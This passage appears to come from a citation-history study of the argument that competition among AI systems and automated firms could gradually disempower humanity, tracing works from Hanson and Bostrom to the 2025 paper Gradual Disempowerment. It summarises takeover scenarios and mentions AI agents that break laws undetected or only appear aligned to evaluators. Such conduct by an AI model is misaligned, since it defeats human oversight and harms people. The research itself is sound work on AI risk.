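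Readers disagreed about how realistic the stories were. One commenter, who assigned the post to everyone he mentored, thought that Critch had assumed too much efficiency, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automated ones. This objection applies to every work on the strict list, since selection requires less competitive actors to lose ground. If they can survive for decades, people have decades to intervene. Another commenter thought that the biggest problems did concern agents and that the post distracted from them.

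### The two lists

| Work | List | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, *If Uploads Come First* (1994) | Strict | Cheap copying lets the values that spread best take over |
| Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) | Broad | Explicit selection, but among space colonists |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) | Strict | Eleven-step argument about uploads and machine minds |
| Bostrom, "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) | Strict | Fuller version of the same argument |
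| Hanson, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) | Broad | Selection among our descendants, not AI in particular |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, chapter 11 (2014) | Strict | Selection among digital workers; citations must concern this chapter or competition |
| Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) | Strict | Competition removes values that don't help to win |
| Alexander, *Ascended Economy* (2016) | Broad | Automation without people; selection possible but unclear |
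| Hanson, *The Age of Em* (2016) | Strict | Employers copy the most productive minds |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) | Broad | Selection within training |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) | Broad | Structure without selection |
| Critch and Krueger, ARCHES (2020) | Broad | Displacement is one risk among many |
| Dafoe, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) | Broad | Erosion of values is one concern within a wider case |
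| Critch's post on agent-agnostic processes (2021) | Strict | Competition replaces slower companies and, eventually, people |

The strict list has seven works and the broad list fourteen, including those seven. Both are open to additions. Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, from the late 1980s, appears in Bostrom's 2002 references and might move the starting date earlier. The lists also leave out three works that Critch named as predecessors. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) explains how societies get stuck in bad arrangements but isn't mainly about AI. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the ascended economy only briefly. The racing paper is left out for the reason already given.

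Four people wrote the seven works on the strict list, and Hanson and Bostrom between them wrote five. Even on the broad list, these two wrote half of the works. Agreement among the early works is therefore much weaker evidence for the argument than it would be if each work had a different author.

### Whether the early works form a line

A later author can continue a line of work only if one already existed. Hanson and Bostrom clearly belong together, since Bostrom cites Hanson's 1994 and 1998 papers in *Existential Risks* and thanks him for comments. Both also make the outcome depend on whether anyone can enforce property rights across great distances, a condition that outsiders might not think of.

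The 2004 chapter thanks Hanson and Wei Dai, who had argued about Hanson's colonisation model on the mailing list in March 1998. Dai suggested that each region would concentrate its resources at its borders and leave the interior relatively untouched, which might explain why astronomers see no sign of colonisation. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model. At this stage a handful of people were reading and correcting one another's drafts.

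The citations hardly show it. Bostrom cites the 1994 paper as one of four references when he defines an upload, but not in the appendix on evolution, where the resemblance is closest. He cites the 1998 paper as describing "a related scenario". Both citations count as background under the coding scheme, so he scores 2 out of a possible 6 for the two earlier works on the broad list. A recent paper can therefore score low despite close contact, though one case can't show how often this happens.

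Bostrom and Hanson both influenced Alexander. He took his proposed remedy in 2014 from Bostrom. In *Book Review* (2016), his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, he recalled that Hanson's blog first astonished him in about 2008 and that Hanson had influenced him more than almost anyone since. *Ascended Economy* followed within days and developed an idea from that review. Alexander also credited the philosopher Nick Land with inspiring the essay, so it has a source outside this line of influence as well.

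The connection to Critch is looser. He names many predecessors, and the body of his post doesn't mention Bostrom or Hanson, though he cites the racing paper that Bostrom co-authored. He credits Alexander for the ascended economy and lists *Meditations on Moloch* separately because its connection to AI risk is less direct. These are background citations. He cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe as a contrast, explaining that they pay little attention to the control loops that interest him. Including a background citation of ARCHES, his own earlier work, he scores 5 out of a possible 39 points for the thirteen other works on the broad list. On the strict list he scores 1 out of 18.

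So the works from 1994 to 2016 form a lineage in the ordinary sense. Hanson and Bostrom are at its centre, and Alexander read them both. Critch joins it mostly by citing Alexander, their successor, rather than Hanson and Bostrom. But he uses Bostrom's word "singleton" without explaining it, which suggests that some of the older ideas were widely known by 2021.

Other shared phrases are less informative. Bostrom called his slow disaster a whimper, and Christiano wrote of going out with a whimper and with a bang. Both phrases come from a T. S. Eliot poem that many people can quote, so they are weak evidence that Christiano had read Bostrom. The disputed condition about property rights would be much better evidence if it appeared in a later paper.

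Even researchers sympathetic to an early work may not have read it. The commenter who praised Critch's post said that Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI as a collection of services, had already expressed its central insight, but that Drexler's report was unreadable "and so no one cared". Merton's remark about signals lost in the noise applies here.

### Whether it was a minority view

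Accounts of this history sometimes say that a minority kept making the argument while everyone else worried about a single superintelligence. A survey from August 2020 offers a partial check. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all.

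| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly takes over the world | 10% to 12.5% |
| Several influence-seeking AIs fail catastrophically (Christiano) | 10% to 12.5% |
| AIs pursue easily measured goals and people lose influence (Christiano) | 10% to 12.5% |
| A war that AI made possible or worse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 10% to 12.5% |
| Other scenarios | 20% |

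The post reports that the mean for each of the five scenarios lay between 15% and 18%. Means can be added, unlike medians, so Christiano's two stories, which involve many AIs, had a combined mean of 30% to 36%, roughly twice that of the single hostile system. Most respondents (69%) also said they had become less confident in the single-system scenario since their first year in the field. By 2020, worrying about a world of many AIs was not a minority position among these researchers.

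Clarke, Carlier and Schuett observed that the single-system scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, almost all of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. They named that scenario "Superintelligence" after Bostrom's book, which also covers multipolar scenarios in chapter 11. In a footnote, they admitted that the name was probably a mistake, because the book describes many scenarios and this is just the one people remember.

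None of this measures support for the selection argument. Neither of Christiano's stories states it, and a respondent who believed it might have chosen one of them, or war, or "other". "Other" had the highest median, and most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one author advised readers to treat the results only as signposts, partly because the scenarios overlap.

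A few writers thus developed the selection argument, but it's unclear how many of their colleagues agreed with them. This matters for the later comparison because, if many colleagues agreed in 2020 without writing about it, a newcomer could have picked up the argument in conversation without reading anything on either list.

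## What the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment cites

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. Its "Related Work" section discusses six of the fourteen early works, so by citation count the paper continues the earlier line. A coder also has to judge whether the authors use those works in their own argument, which depends on where selection enters that argument.

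### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they could not run without them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to carry it on. This dependence gives people influence even where they have no vote. If AI systems can do the work instead, people lose that influence.

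"Gradual Disempowerment" points to rentier states, which live on income from oil or minerals and so need less from their citizens. Taxes on AI companies could have a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a state raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of its workers go on strike, it loses 8% of its revenue and has a strong reason to find out what they want. If taxes on AI companies later replace most of that income, and wages supply only 10% of revenue, the state loses only 1% in the same strike.

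A government could try to protect people's jobs by law, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think that people everywhere could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together in this way, and that humanity might even die out. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

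One objection is that somebody will still own the AI companies. If the owners keep control of their property, a few people end up with enormous power, which would be bad for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. To support its stronger conclusion that humanity as a whole loses control, "Gradual Disempowerment" has to explain why the owners would lose control too.

### Where selection enters

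Most of the argument is about incentives. Once a state could tax machines, it would depend less on its workers, even if its share of the world's resources were fixed (the frozen-shares test) or it had no rivals (the monopoly test). Workers would therefore lose influence in both cases, and the incentive to automate to save money would also remain.

Competitive selection matters when some companies or owners resist handing control to AI. A company might keep people in charge because its directors foresee where automation leads. If market shares were fixed, it could do so indefinitely, and people would always run some institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect such companies to lose out to less scrupulous ones. The same reasoning answers the objection about owners, because the holdings of those who insist on understanding and approving what their AI systems do will tend to grow more slowly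 than the holdings of those who don't.

The claim that nearly everyone loses nearly all of their influence depends on selection, while the weaker claim that most people lose much of it does not. If "Gradual Disempowerment" took something essential from the earlier line of writing, it was most likely the step in which those who hold out are displaced.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also treats culture as something that evolves. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to spread less, and this check weakens if AI systems can pass ideas on among themselves. This is selection among ideas, so it falls outside the definition used here, which covers only AIs, firms and states.

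### Ten works in "Related Work"

The January 2025 version lists about 70 references, many of which support points about labour markets, politics and culture. The six early works make up roughly 9% of the total. Section 7, "Related Work", just before the conclusion, discusses them with four later works.

Hendrycks's 2023 paper is one of the four. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell classify the ways AI could harm a whole society. A 2024 paper by Atoosa Kasirzadeh is about risks that build up slowly. In the most recent, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch warns of "extinction by industrial dehumanization", in which industry gradually stops needing people.

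| Work | List | Where it appears | Role | What it shares with the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) | Strict | Section 7 | Background | Slow loss of what people value |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Strict | Introduction and section 7 | Background | Digital workers compete with people |
| Alexander, *Ascended Economy* (2016) | Broad | Section 7 | Background | Companies trade without people |
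| Hanson, *The Age of Em* (2016) | Strict | Section 7 | Background | Copied minds do nearly all the work |
| Christiano, *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) | Broad | Section 7 | Background | People gradually lose influence |
| Critch and Krueger, ARCHES (2020) | Broad | Section 7 | Background | Unemployment as a step towards extinction |
| Hendrycks (2023) | Neither | Section 7 | Background | Competition favours less scrupulous AIs |
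| Critch and Russell (2023) | Neither | Introduction and section 7 | Background, but close to "built on" | The production web |
| Kasirzadeh (2024) | Neither | Section 7 | Background | Harm accumulates |
| Critch (2024) | Neither | Section 7 | Background | Industry without people |

All ten count as background because the argument is complete before section 7 begins. The first sentence of the introduction also cites *Superintelligence* and *TASRA*, but only to support the general point that AI may pose a large-scale or existential risk. *Superintelligence* counts as a match because section 7 cites it among accounts of gradual loss. The citation in the introduction would not be enough, since that sentence is not about competition.

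"Gradual Disempowerment" scores 6 out of 42 on the broad list and 3 out of 21 on the strict list, and no early work scores more than 1. A stricter coder might count some of these citations as contrasts, because the paper mentions earlier accounts partly to set its own apart. Even if all six were contrasts, the broad score would rise only to 12.

By this measure, Kulveit and colleagues mainly survey the earlier work rather than build on it. They may still have learned from it. Authors often group their predecessors in one section regardless of how much they owe them, and in 2002 Bostrom gave even Hanson only background citations. Krueger had also co-written ARCHES, so he almost certainly knew the subject already.

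The idea most likely borrowed without citation is the distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment, which closely resembles Bostrom's distinction between holding a shrinking share and dying out. But economists have long distinguished relative from absolute poverty, and since the paper begins with labour markets, the idea could easily have come from them.

### Early works that are missing

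Section 7 omits four works on the strict list: Hanson's 1994 paper, Bostrom's 2004 chapter, *Meditations on Moloch* and Critch's post of 2021.

The missing Bostrom chapter matters least, because the authors do cite his 2002 article, an earlier version of the same argument.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's *Ascended Economy*, where the role of selection is unclear, but not his *Meditations on Moloch*, where it is explicit. The choice suits their paper, which is mostly about incentives.

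The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues cites Bostrom, Hanson and Alexander directly. In this respect it is closer to the early writers than Critch's post, which drew on Bostrom and Hanson mostly through Alexander.

### The production web's route into the paper

The paper includes the production web, the main story in Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, but doesn't cite the post. The story reached the paper through *TASRA*, which Critch wrote with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the 2021 post, Critch recalls conversations with Russell about whether Russell's book *Human Compatible* focused too much on individual agents.

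Critch and Russell sort harms by who is responsible for them. They ask, for example, whether one group created the technology, whether it expected a large effect and whether it intended harm. The production web is an example of harm for which no single group is accountable. A milder, real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes.

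People reversed the crash, but Critch and Russell doubt that this will always be possible, because a society may come to depend on the system that harms it. They compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees.

The 2023 version of the production web opens with the same sentence as the 2021 post, and much of the rest is identical or nearly so. Some of the changes make selection more prominent. In the 2021 post, companies that did not automate "begin to fall behind". In the 2023 version, companies that insist on human workers cannot match their rivals' prices, and almost every company either automates fully or closes.

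The companies' aims also differ. In the post, each company roughly maximises production, while in *TASRA* each pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which its software learned by imitating human executives. The post ends with people dying out, whereas in *TASRA* they may still manage to shut the companies down, though this would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

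Critch and Russell then reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Institutions hand control to AI under competitive pressure, both to work faster and because automated companies prefer to deal with one another.
3. People cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. Once the companies form a closed loop, they have no economic reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

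Because companies in the second step prefer automated partners, it becomes harder for others to avoid automating. If two automated companies can settle a contract in an hour and a company with human negotiators needs a week, the slower company loses suppliers and customers even if its prices are competitive.

Kulveit and colleagues quote this four-step analysis, which Critch and Russell wrote for *TASRA*. The quoted words do not appear in the 2021 post, although the story they summarise comes from there. The citation is a borderline case because the fourth step is close to the 2025 paper's central claim that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Under the coding rule it is background, since Kulveit and colleagues argue for each step themselves before quoting the analysis, but coders could reasonably disagree.

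### Why *TASRA* hides the older post

*TASRA* does not cite the 2021 post, ARCHES or Christiano. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the point that automated processes can cause harm when nobody in particular is responsible. They also cite *Superintelligence*, but that citation does not count as a match because it appears in a list of works on superintelligent machines. *TASRA* therefore scores 0 out of 21 on the strict list, even though it reuses much of a work on that list by one of its own authors.

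Critch (2023) announced the paper on the Alignment Forum in a post also titled *TASRA*, and said that many of the paper's ideas would not be new to readers there. He directed them to the page with the production web but didn't link to the older post. Regular readers may have recognised the story, but anyone who found the paper elsewhere would naturally have dated the story to 2023.

Read literally, the definition of uncredited borrowing covers this case, because Critch knew the early work and did not cite it. But the category is meant for borrowing from other people, so coders should separately record cases where authors reuse their own work.

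Kulveit almost certainly knew the 2021 post. *The self-unalignment problem*, which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, linked to it in April 2023, 21 months before the disempowerment paper appeared. Hadshar might have added the link, but Kulveit presumably saw it. He and his co-authors may have preferred *TASRA* simply because it is a paper, with a formal analysis that is easy to quote.

The 2025 paper also cites Critch's October 2024 post, which links to the 2021 post containing the original production web. The paper's reference to *TASRA* does not lead back to that post.

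The 2024 post treats industrial dehumanization as a separate danger from losing control of AI. Critch thinks successionism, the view that AI should take humanity's place, helps drive this dehumanization, and he proposes to resist it by building up industries that care for people, above all healthcare. A commenter on the forum version of the post doubted that the danger was separate, arguing that technology advanced enough to run industry without people would also let someone kill everyone quickly, by accident or on purpose. Similar doubts apply to *Gradual Disempowerment*, since a slow decline can reach its end only if nothing faster happens first.

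Both routes are citations through a successor, and counting them raises the number of strict-list works with some link to the paper from three to four out of seven. Because of them, a citation map made from reference lists alone would date the production web to 2023, after the cutoff, and count it as part of the revival.

*TASRA* leaves out two variants of the 2021 story. In one, countries compete to loosen their rules. In the other, the fastest variant, automated organisations run news sites that praise the new economy and give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from supporting regulation. These passages illustrate a claim that Kulveit and colleagues later made, that economic power can be used to influence politics and culture.

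### What the authors claim as new

Kulveit and colleagues say discussion of AI risk largely focuses on two scenarios, deliberate misuse and takeover by misaligned AI, and they offer gradual disempowerment as an alternative. They acknowledge predecessors and claim to develop the concept. Their most original contribution is probably the general account of how economies, cultures and states all come to need people less, and how each change makes the others harder to resist. Critch's stories contain parts of this account, but he does not develop them into a theory.

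The 2025 paper's description of the field is only partly right. Critch and Russell had similarly complained in 2023 that most papers on large-scale risks were about a single misaligned system. That complaint fits the published work, but the researchers surveyed in 2020 already thought scenarios with many AIs were at least as likely as a takeover by one. The focus on many AIs was therefore newer in print than in researchers' thinking.

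Later writers have sometimes described the idea as newer than its authors did. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists *TASRA* and *Gradual Disempowerment* as related work, but it describes *TASRA* as a classification by intent and does not mention that the two papers share a story. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) refers to a "new class" of scenarios and credits Kulveit and colleagues with introducing the concept. All its examples of the gradual hypothesis date from 2025. It cites *Superintelligence* among the conventional accounts in which AI rapidly seizes control, although chapter 11 of the book discusses multipolar scenarios.

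## Other works since 2022 and the citation network they form

Kulveit and colleagues cite six of the fourteen early works. *TASRA* cites only one in a way that counts, although Critch, one of its two authors, wrote two of the others. These papers differ too much to show what is usual, so this section adds more works, including a philosopher's paper, a technical report, a sociological critique and a reader's bibliography. Together with works already discussed, they form a citation network small enough to analyse by hand.

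### Slow harm without selection

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Under the "decisive" hypothesis, an extremely capable system causes it in one abrupt event. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms wear society down until a further shock makes it collapse. In Kasirzadeh's example of the accumulative kind, set in 2040, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, governments watch nearly everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

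This resembles gradual disempowerment, but competition contributes little to it. Fakes would spoil public debate even if every firm kept its present market share, and a single developer without rivals could still sell surveillance tools to governments. The scenario would still happen under both the frozen-shares test and the monopoly test, so selection isn't its cause. Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, which studies how a local failure, such as a broken power station, spreads through a network. She didn't particularly need the selection argument, so its absence is only weak evidence that she didn't know it.

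Kasirzadeh illustrates the decisive view by quoting Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) on the danger that people might give the first superintelligence a goal that leads it to annihilate them. The passage fits that view, but the same article contains Bostrom's eleven-step argument about the slow erosion of human values. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh observes that the philosopher Toby Ord contrasted sudden with gradual catastrophes when he compared nuclear weapons with climate change, and she adds that nobody had made the point about existential risks from AI. Bostrom had made something close to it 22 years earlier, in the article she quotes.

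Under the coding rules, this citation is a contrast and earns 2 points. Kasirzadeh may well have read the whole article, but quoting it on a runaway superintelligence doesn't show that she noticed the argument about competition. Coders already ignore citations of *Superintelligence* that have nothing to do with competition or gradual loss, and it makes sense to treat *Existential Risks* the same way, which lowers her score to 0. Kulveit and colleagues keep their point because they cite the article among accounts of gradual loss.

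Coders should also record which version of a paper they read. Kasirzadeh's paper first appeared in January 2024, but the version forthcoming in *Philosophical Studies* lists a web page that she visited on 29 December 2024. By then, Hendrycks's paper and *TASRA* had been out for about a year and a half or more, and she cites neither. Those omissions would look less significant if judged by the earlier date.

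### Selection among AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to the selection argument. Its 44 authors include Kulveit and Kasirzadeh, and it lists selection pressure as one of seven factors that could make groups of AI agents dangerous. Developers and users decide which systems to copy, keep or drop, and those choices shape how later systems behave. Competition could favour deceptive, aggressive or spiteful agents, especially if developers reward an agent for beating others rather than simply for doing well. The report also separates selection from competition, because rivals can put pressure on one another even when none of them can adapt.

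One of its case studies is an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which copies of an AI model played a repeated game of cooperation and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Copies of Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini often fell below 60%. The lasting cooperation among copies of Claude gives some support to critics who doubt that competition must reward ruthlessness, though not much, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and the game leaves out most of what firms compete over.

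In their survey of related work, Hammond and colleagues say that Hendrycks views these risks in evolutionary terms and that his approach is mostly limited to competitive pressure on firms and states. They credit ARCHES and *TASRA* with "illuminating vignettes" but contrast these with their own examples, which they say will be more concrete and smaller in scale.

*Superintelligence* is harder to code. The section on selection cites it, along with two other works, to show that people have worried before about training that selects for undesirable traits. The section then says that few have considered how pressures specific to many interacting agents could do this. Bostrom is therefore cited for an older, narrower worry, although Chapter 11 of his book discusses selection among digital workers, which is closer to the section's subject. A coder who goes by the claim that the citation supports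 will record no match, because the claim concerns training, while one who goes by the section's subject will record a contrast, worth 2 points.

On evolution, the authors cite Lewontin's 1958 work on traits whose success depends on how common they are, and later research on animal conflict and honest signalling. Anyone with that background could make a selection argument about AI without drawing on Hanson or Bostrom, which makes independent reinvention more plausible in general. But these authors also knew Hendrycks's paper.

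### What people select AI for

Some recent authors accept that selection acts on AI but disagree about what it favours. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), organisms became selfish because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. On this view, we should expect AI to flatter and obey its users, not dominate them. The paper cites Richard Dawkins for the biology and a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for the fear that AI will try to seize control.

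This reply addresses a claim about what an AI would want, and it has less force against the claim that competition favours whatever spreads best. In the earlier example of ten firms, the tenth firm's agent breaks the law without getting caught and is extremely useful to its owner, so selection for usefulness to one customer can still harm everybody else.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models mathematically how people influence the evolution of AI by deciding which systems to fund, deploy and copy. In the model, systems that behave badly are penalized. In the simplest case, where systems are classified perfectly, the type with the highest growth factor wins. The paper examines whether such control produces real alignment or other ways of responding to human demands, since a system might only appear aligned to its evaluators. It also examines whether alignment would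 last once AI systems could replicate without human permission.

Suppose the number of aligned systems grows by 10% a year and the number of unaligned ones by 20%. If a penalty cuts the second rate to 5% and evaluators catch every offender, the aligned systems grow faster. If evaluators catch only half, the unaligned systems grow by about 12.5% on average, which is still faster than the aligned ones. Evaluators have to catch more than two-thirds to reverse this. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore partly about who does the selecting and how well they can see what they are choosing.

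A wider sample should include critics of the selection argument as well as supporters, because the version that critics answer shows which literature reached them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, for example, takes the fear it cites from a book published in 2025.

### Where a critic and a reader begin the story

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He says the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. As examples of resistance, he points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to present-day strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

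The objection bears directly on whether restraint puts a competitor at a disadvantage. If customers, voters and unions punish firms for replacing people, those firms may grow no faster than the rest. But differences between regions can also aid selection, as in the variant of Critch's 2021 story where countries compete to loosen their rules. Jedlička doesn't cite the post or answer this point. A break in the citation record can thus lead a critic to miss a reply that somebody has already published.

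None of Jedlička's citations counts as a citation of the early works. Scott Alexander appears on his reference list only as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Jedlička groups with accounts of rapid takeover. Allan Dafoe appears only for a 2015 article on technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society adapts. Jedlička cites the article when he defines that term. Dafoe argues in it that economic and military competition pushes societies along particular technological paths, which is close to the selection argument but isn't specifically about AI.

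Jedlička and Kasirzadeh both cite Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 newspaper article. Kasirzadeh mentions it as an early hint that machines might dominate humanity, and Jedlička as an account of backlash against machines. Judging by its title, it could also be cited as an ancestor of the selection argument. If Butler's article were on the strict list, each author would gain a point for a background citation.

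In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) traces the lineage as a reader. He had just finished an online course on AI strategy and wanted to collect the main texts on the subject. The section on the core thesis has ten entries, starting with Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), which he calls a "precursor". Next come a 2022 article on AI that substitutes for workers, then *TASRA*, then *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls the "anchor paper". The other six entries date from 2025 or 2026. Hanson, Bostrom and Hendrycks do not appear.

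Collins describes the danger as competitive pressure that drives companies and states to take humans out of decisions. He has therefore picked up something very like the selection argument, with a history that begins in 2019. He does use older work elsewhere. His section on automation and lost skills goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators who handle only the exceptional cases get too little practice to handle them well. He says the list reflects his own outlook and that he plans to add to it, so the omissions reflect what one well-informed reader happened to come across and don't show that he would reject the missing works.

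| Work | Early works cited, with role | Strict score (out of 21) | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | *Existential Risks*: contrast | 2 | Falls to 0 if the cited passage must concern competition or gradual loss |
| Hammond and colleagues, sections on related work and selection | ARCHES: contrast | 0 | Rises to 2 if *Superintelligence* counts; also cites Hendrycks and *TASRA* |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* | None | 0 | *Superintelligence* represents sudden takeover |
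| Collins | *What Failure Looks Like*: background | 0 | The lineage starts in 2019 |

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, scored 3 on the same scale, and *TASRA* scored 0. None of these six works builds on a text from the strict list, but they do cite one another or other works published since 2022. Hendrycks's paper, *TASRA* and *Gradual Disempowerment* have become the usual references, and a newcomer who starts from them may see no reason to look further back. The six works are not a random sample, so their scores can't show how common such omissions are across the field.

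### Shared references

Bibliographic coupling, the overlap between two reference lists, is a common way to measure how closely two works are related. Dividing by the lengths of the lists prevents long ones from scoring highly just because they are long:

cosine = shared references / √(length of list A × length of list B)

Hendrycks's 2023 paper has 87 references, and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues has 70. They appear to share two, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Their cosine similarity is therefore 2/√(87 × 70), or about 0.026. It would be about 0.90 if the earlier paper had also cited all 70 of the later paper's references.

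Kulveit and colleagues cite Hendrycks, although this figure alone might suggest that the two papers have almost nothing to do with each other. Coupling misses the citation because it measures only the overlap between the two reference lists, and Hendrycks's paper is not on its own list.

The low figure still shows that the two papers share few sources. Hendrycks argues largely from biology, while Kulveit and colleagues argue from economics, culture and politics, and neither of the shared books is mainly about competition among AIs. Coupling can't show whether Kulveit and colleagues worked out their argument separately and added Hendrycks when they surveyed related work, or learned part of it from him and then gathered their own evidence.

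Higher figures can be misleading too. Collins lists 20 references and Jedlička about 120, with two in common, one of which is *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their cosine is about 0.041, higher than for Hendrycks and Kulveit, mainly because Collins's list is short. Kasirzadeh's list and the multi-agent report's appear to share at least eight references, including a study of cascading failures in connected networks. Few of the eight have much to do with selection. Kasirzadeh also advised on every section of the report, so some of the overlap may reflect her reading.

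Jehn and colleagues used a refinement called fractional counting, which gives less weight to popular references. Each shared reference adds 1 to the link between two papers, divided by the number of citations it has in the dataset. Suppose a dataset contains 200 citations of *Superintelligence* and 50 of *Human Compatible*. Two papers that cite both books would have 1/200 + 1/50, or 0.025, added to their link. If they also both cited Bostrom's 2004 chapter, and it had only five citations in the dataset, that would add 0.2. This suits the study of lineages, since two authors who cite the same obscure chapter are more likely to have a common source than two who cite the same bestseller.

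Jehn and colleagues also discarded documents that shared at most one reference with the main group. This is reasonable for mapping a whole field, because such documents are mostly irrelevant. But a paper whose author reinvented the selection argument in isolation might share no references with the others, so this step would remove the papers most relevant to a study of reinvention. They did go through the unconnected documents by hand and brought a few back into their discussion. A study of reinvention ought to start with the discarded documents.

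### Following the routes through the network

Main path analysis, which Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced in 1989, follows citations from the oldest works in a network to the newest. It weights each citation by how many routes pass through it, then looks for the most heavily weighted chain.

The network below contains 12 works and 17 confirmed citations. A starting point is a work that cites nothing else in the network, and an end point is a work that nothing else in the network cites. "Routes in" is the number of citation paths to a work from all starting points, and "routes out" is the number of paths from it to all end points. Starting points have one route in, and end points have one route out.

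| Work | Cites, within this network | Routes in | Routes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, *If Uploads Come First* (1994) | – | 1 | 5 |
| Hanson, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) | – | 1 | 5 |
| Bostrom, *Existential Risks* (2002) | Both Hanson papers | 2 | 5 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | – | 1 | 10 |
| Alexander, *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) | *Superintelligence* | 1 | 2 |
| Critch's post of 2021 | *Meditations on Moloch* | 1 | 2 |
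| Hendrycks (2023) | *Superintelligence* | 1 | 2 |
| Kasirzadeh (2024) | *Existential Risks*, *Superintelligence* | 3 | 3 |
| Critch's post of 2024 | Critch's post of 2021 | 1 | 2 |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | *Existential Risks*, *Superintelligence*, Hendrycks, Kasirzadeh, Critch's post of 2024 | 8 | 2 |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) | *Superintelligence*, Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues | 12 | 1 |
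| Collins (2026) | Kulveit and colleagues | 8 | 1 |

The number of routes into a work is the sum of the routes into everything it cites. Kulveit and colleagues cite *Existential Risks* (2 routes), *Superintelligence* (1), Hendrycks (1), Kasirzadeh (3) and Critch's 2024 post (1), for a total of 8. The weight of a citation is the number of routes into the cited work multiplied by the number of routes out of the citing one. For Kasirzadeh's citation of *Existential Risks*, this is 2 × 3, or 6. As a check, the routes into the two end points (12 and 8) and the routes out of the three starting points (5, 5 and 10) both add up to 20.

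One version of the method adds the weights along each chain and picks the chain with the largest total. Here that chain starts with either of Hanson's papers, runs through *Existential Risks*, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, and ends at either of the 2026 texts. Its weights are 5, 6, 6 and 8, which total 25.

This chain is weaker evidence of continuity from 1994 to 2026 than it looks, because it depends on Kasirzadeh's citation of Bostrom. That citation concerns a superintelligence that annihilates humanity in one stroke, not the selection argument. Main path analysis treats every citation alike, so it can't detect this difference.

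Three citations concern sudden takeover, namely Kasirzadeh's two citations of Bostrom and Jedlička's citation of *Superintelligence*. If we remove them, Kasirzadeh's paper becomes a starting point and the number of routes falls from 20 to 13. The heaviest chain then runs from *Superintelligence* through *Meditations on Moloch*, Critch's two posts, and Kulveit and colleagues to one of the 2026 texts, with a total weight of 14 (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 6). The chain from Hanson through *Existential Risks* straight to Kulveit and colleagues comes second, with 12 (2 + 4 + 6).

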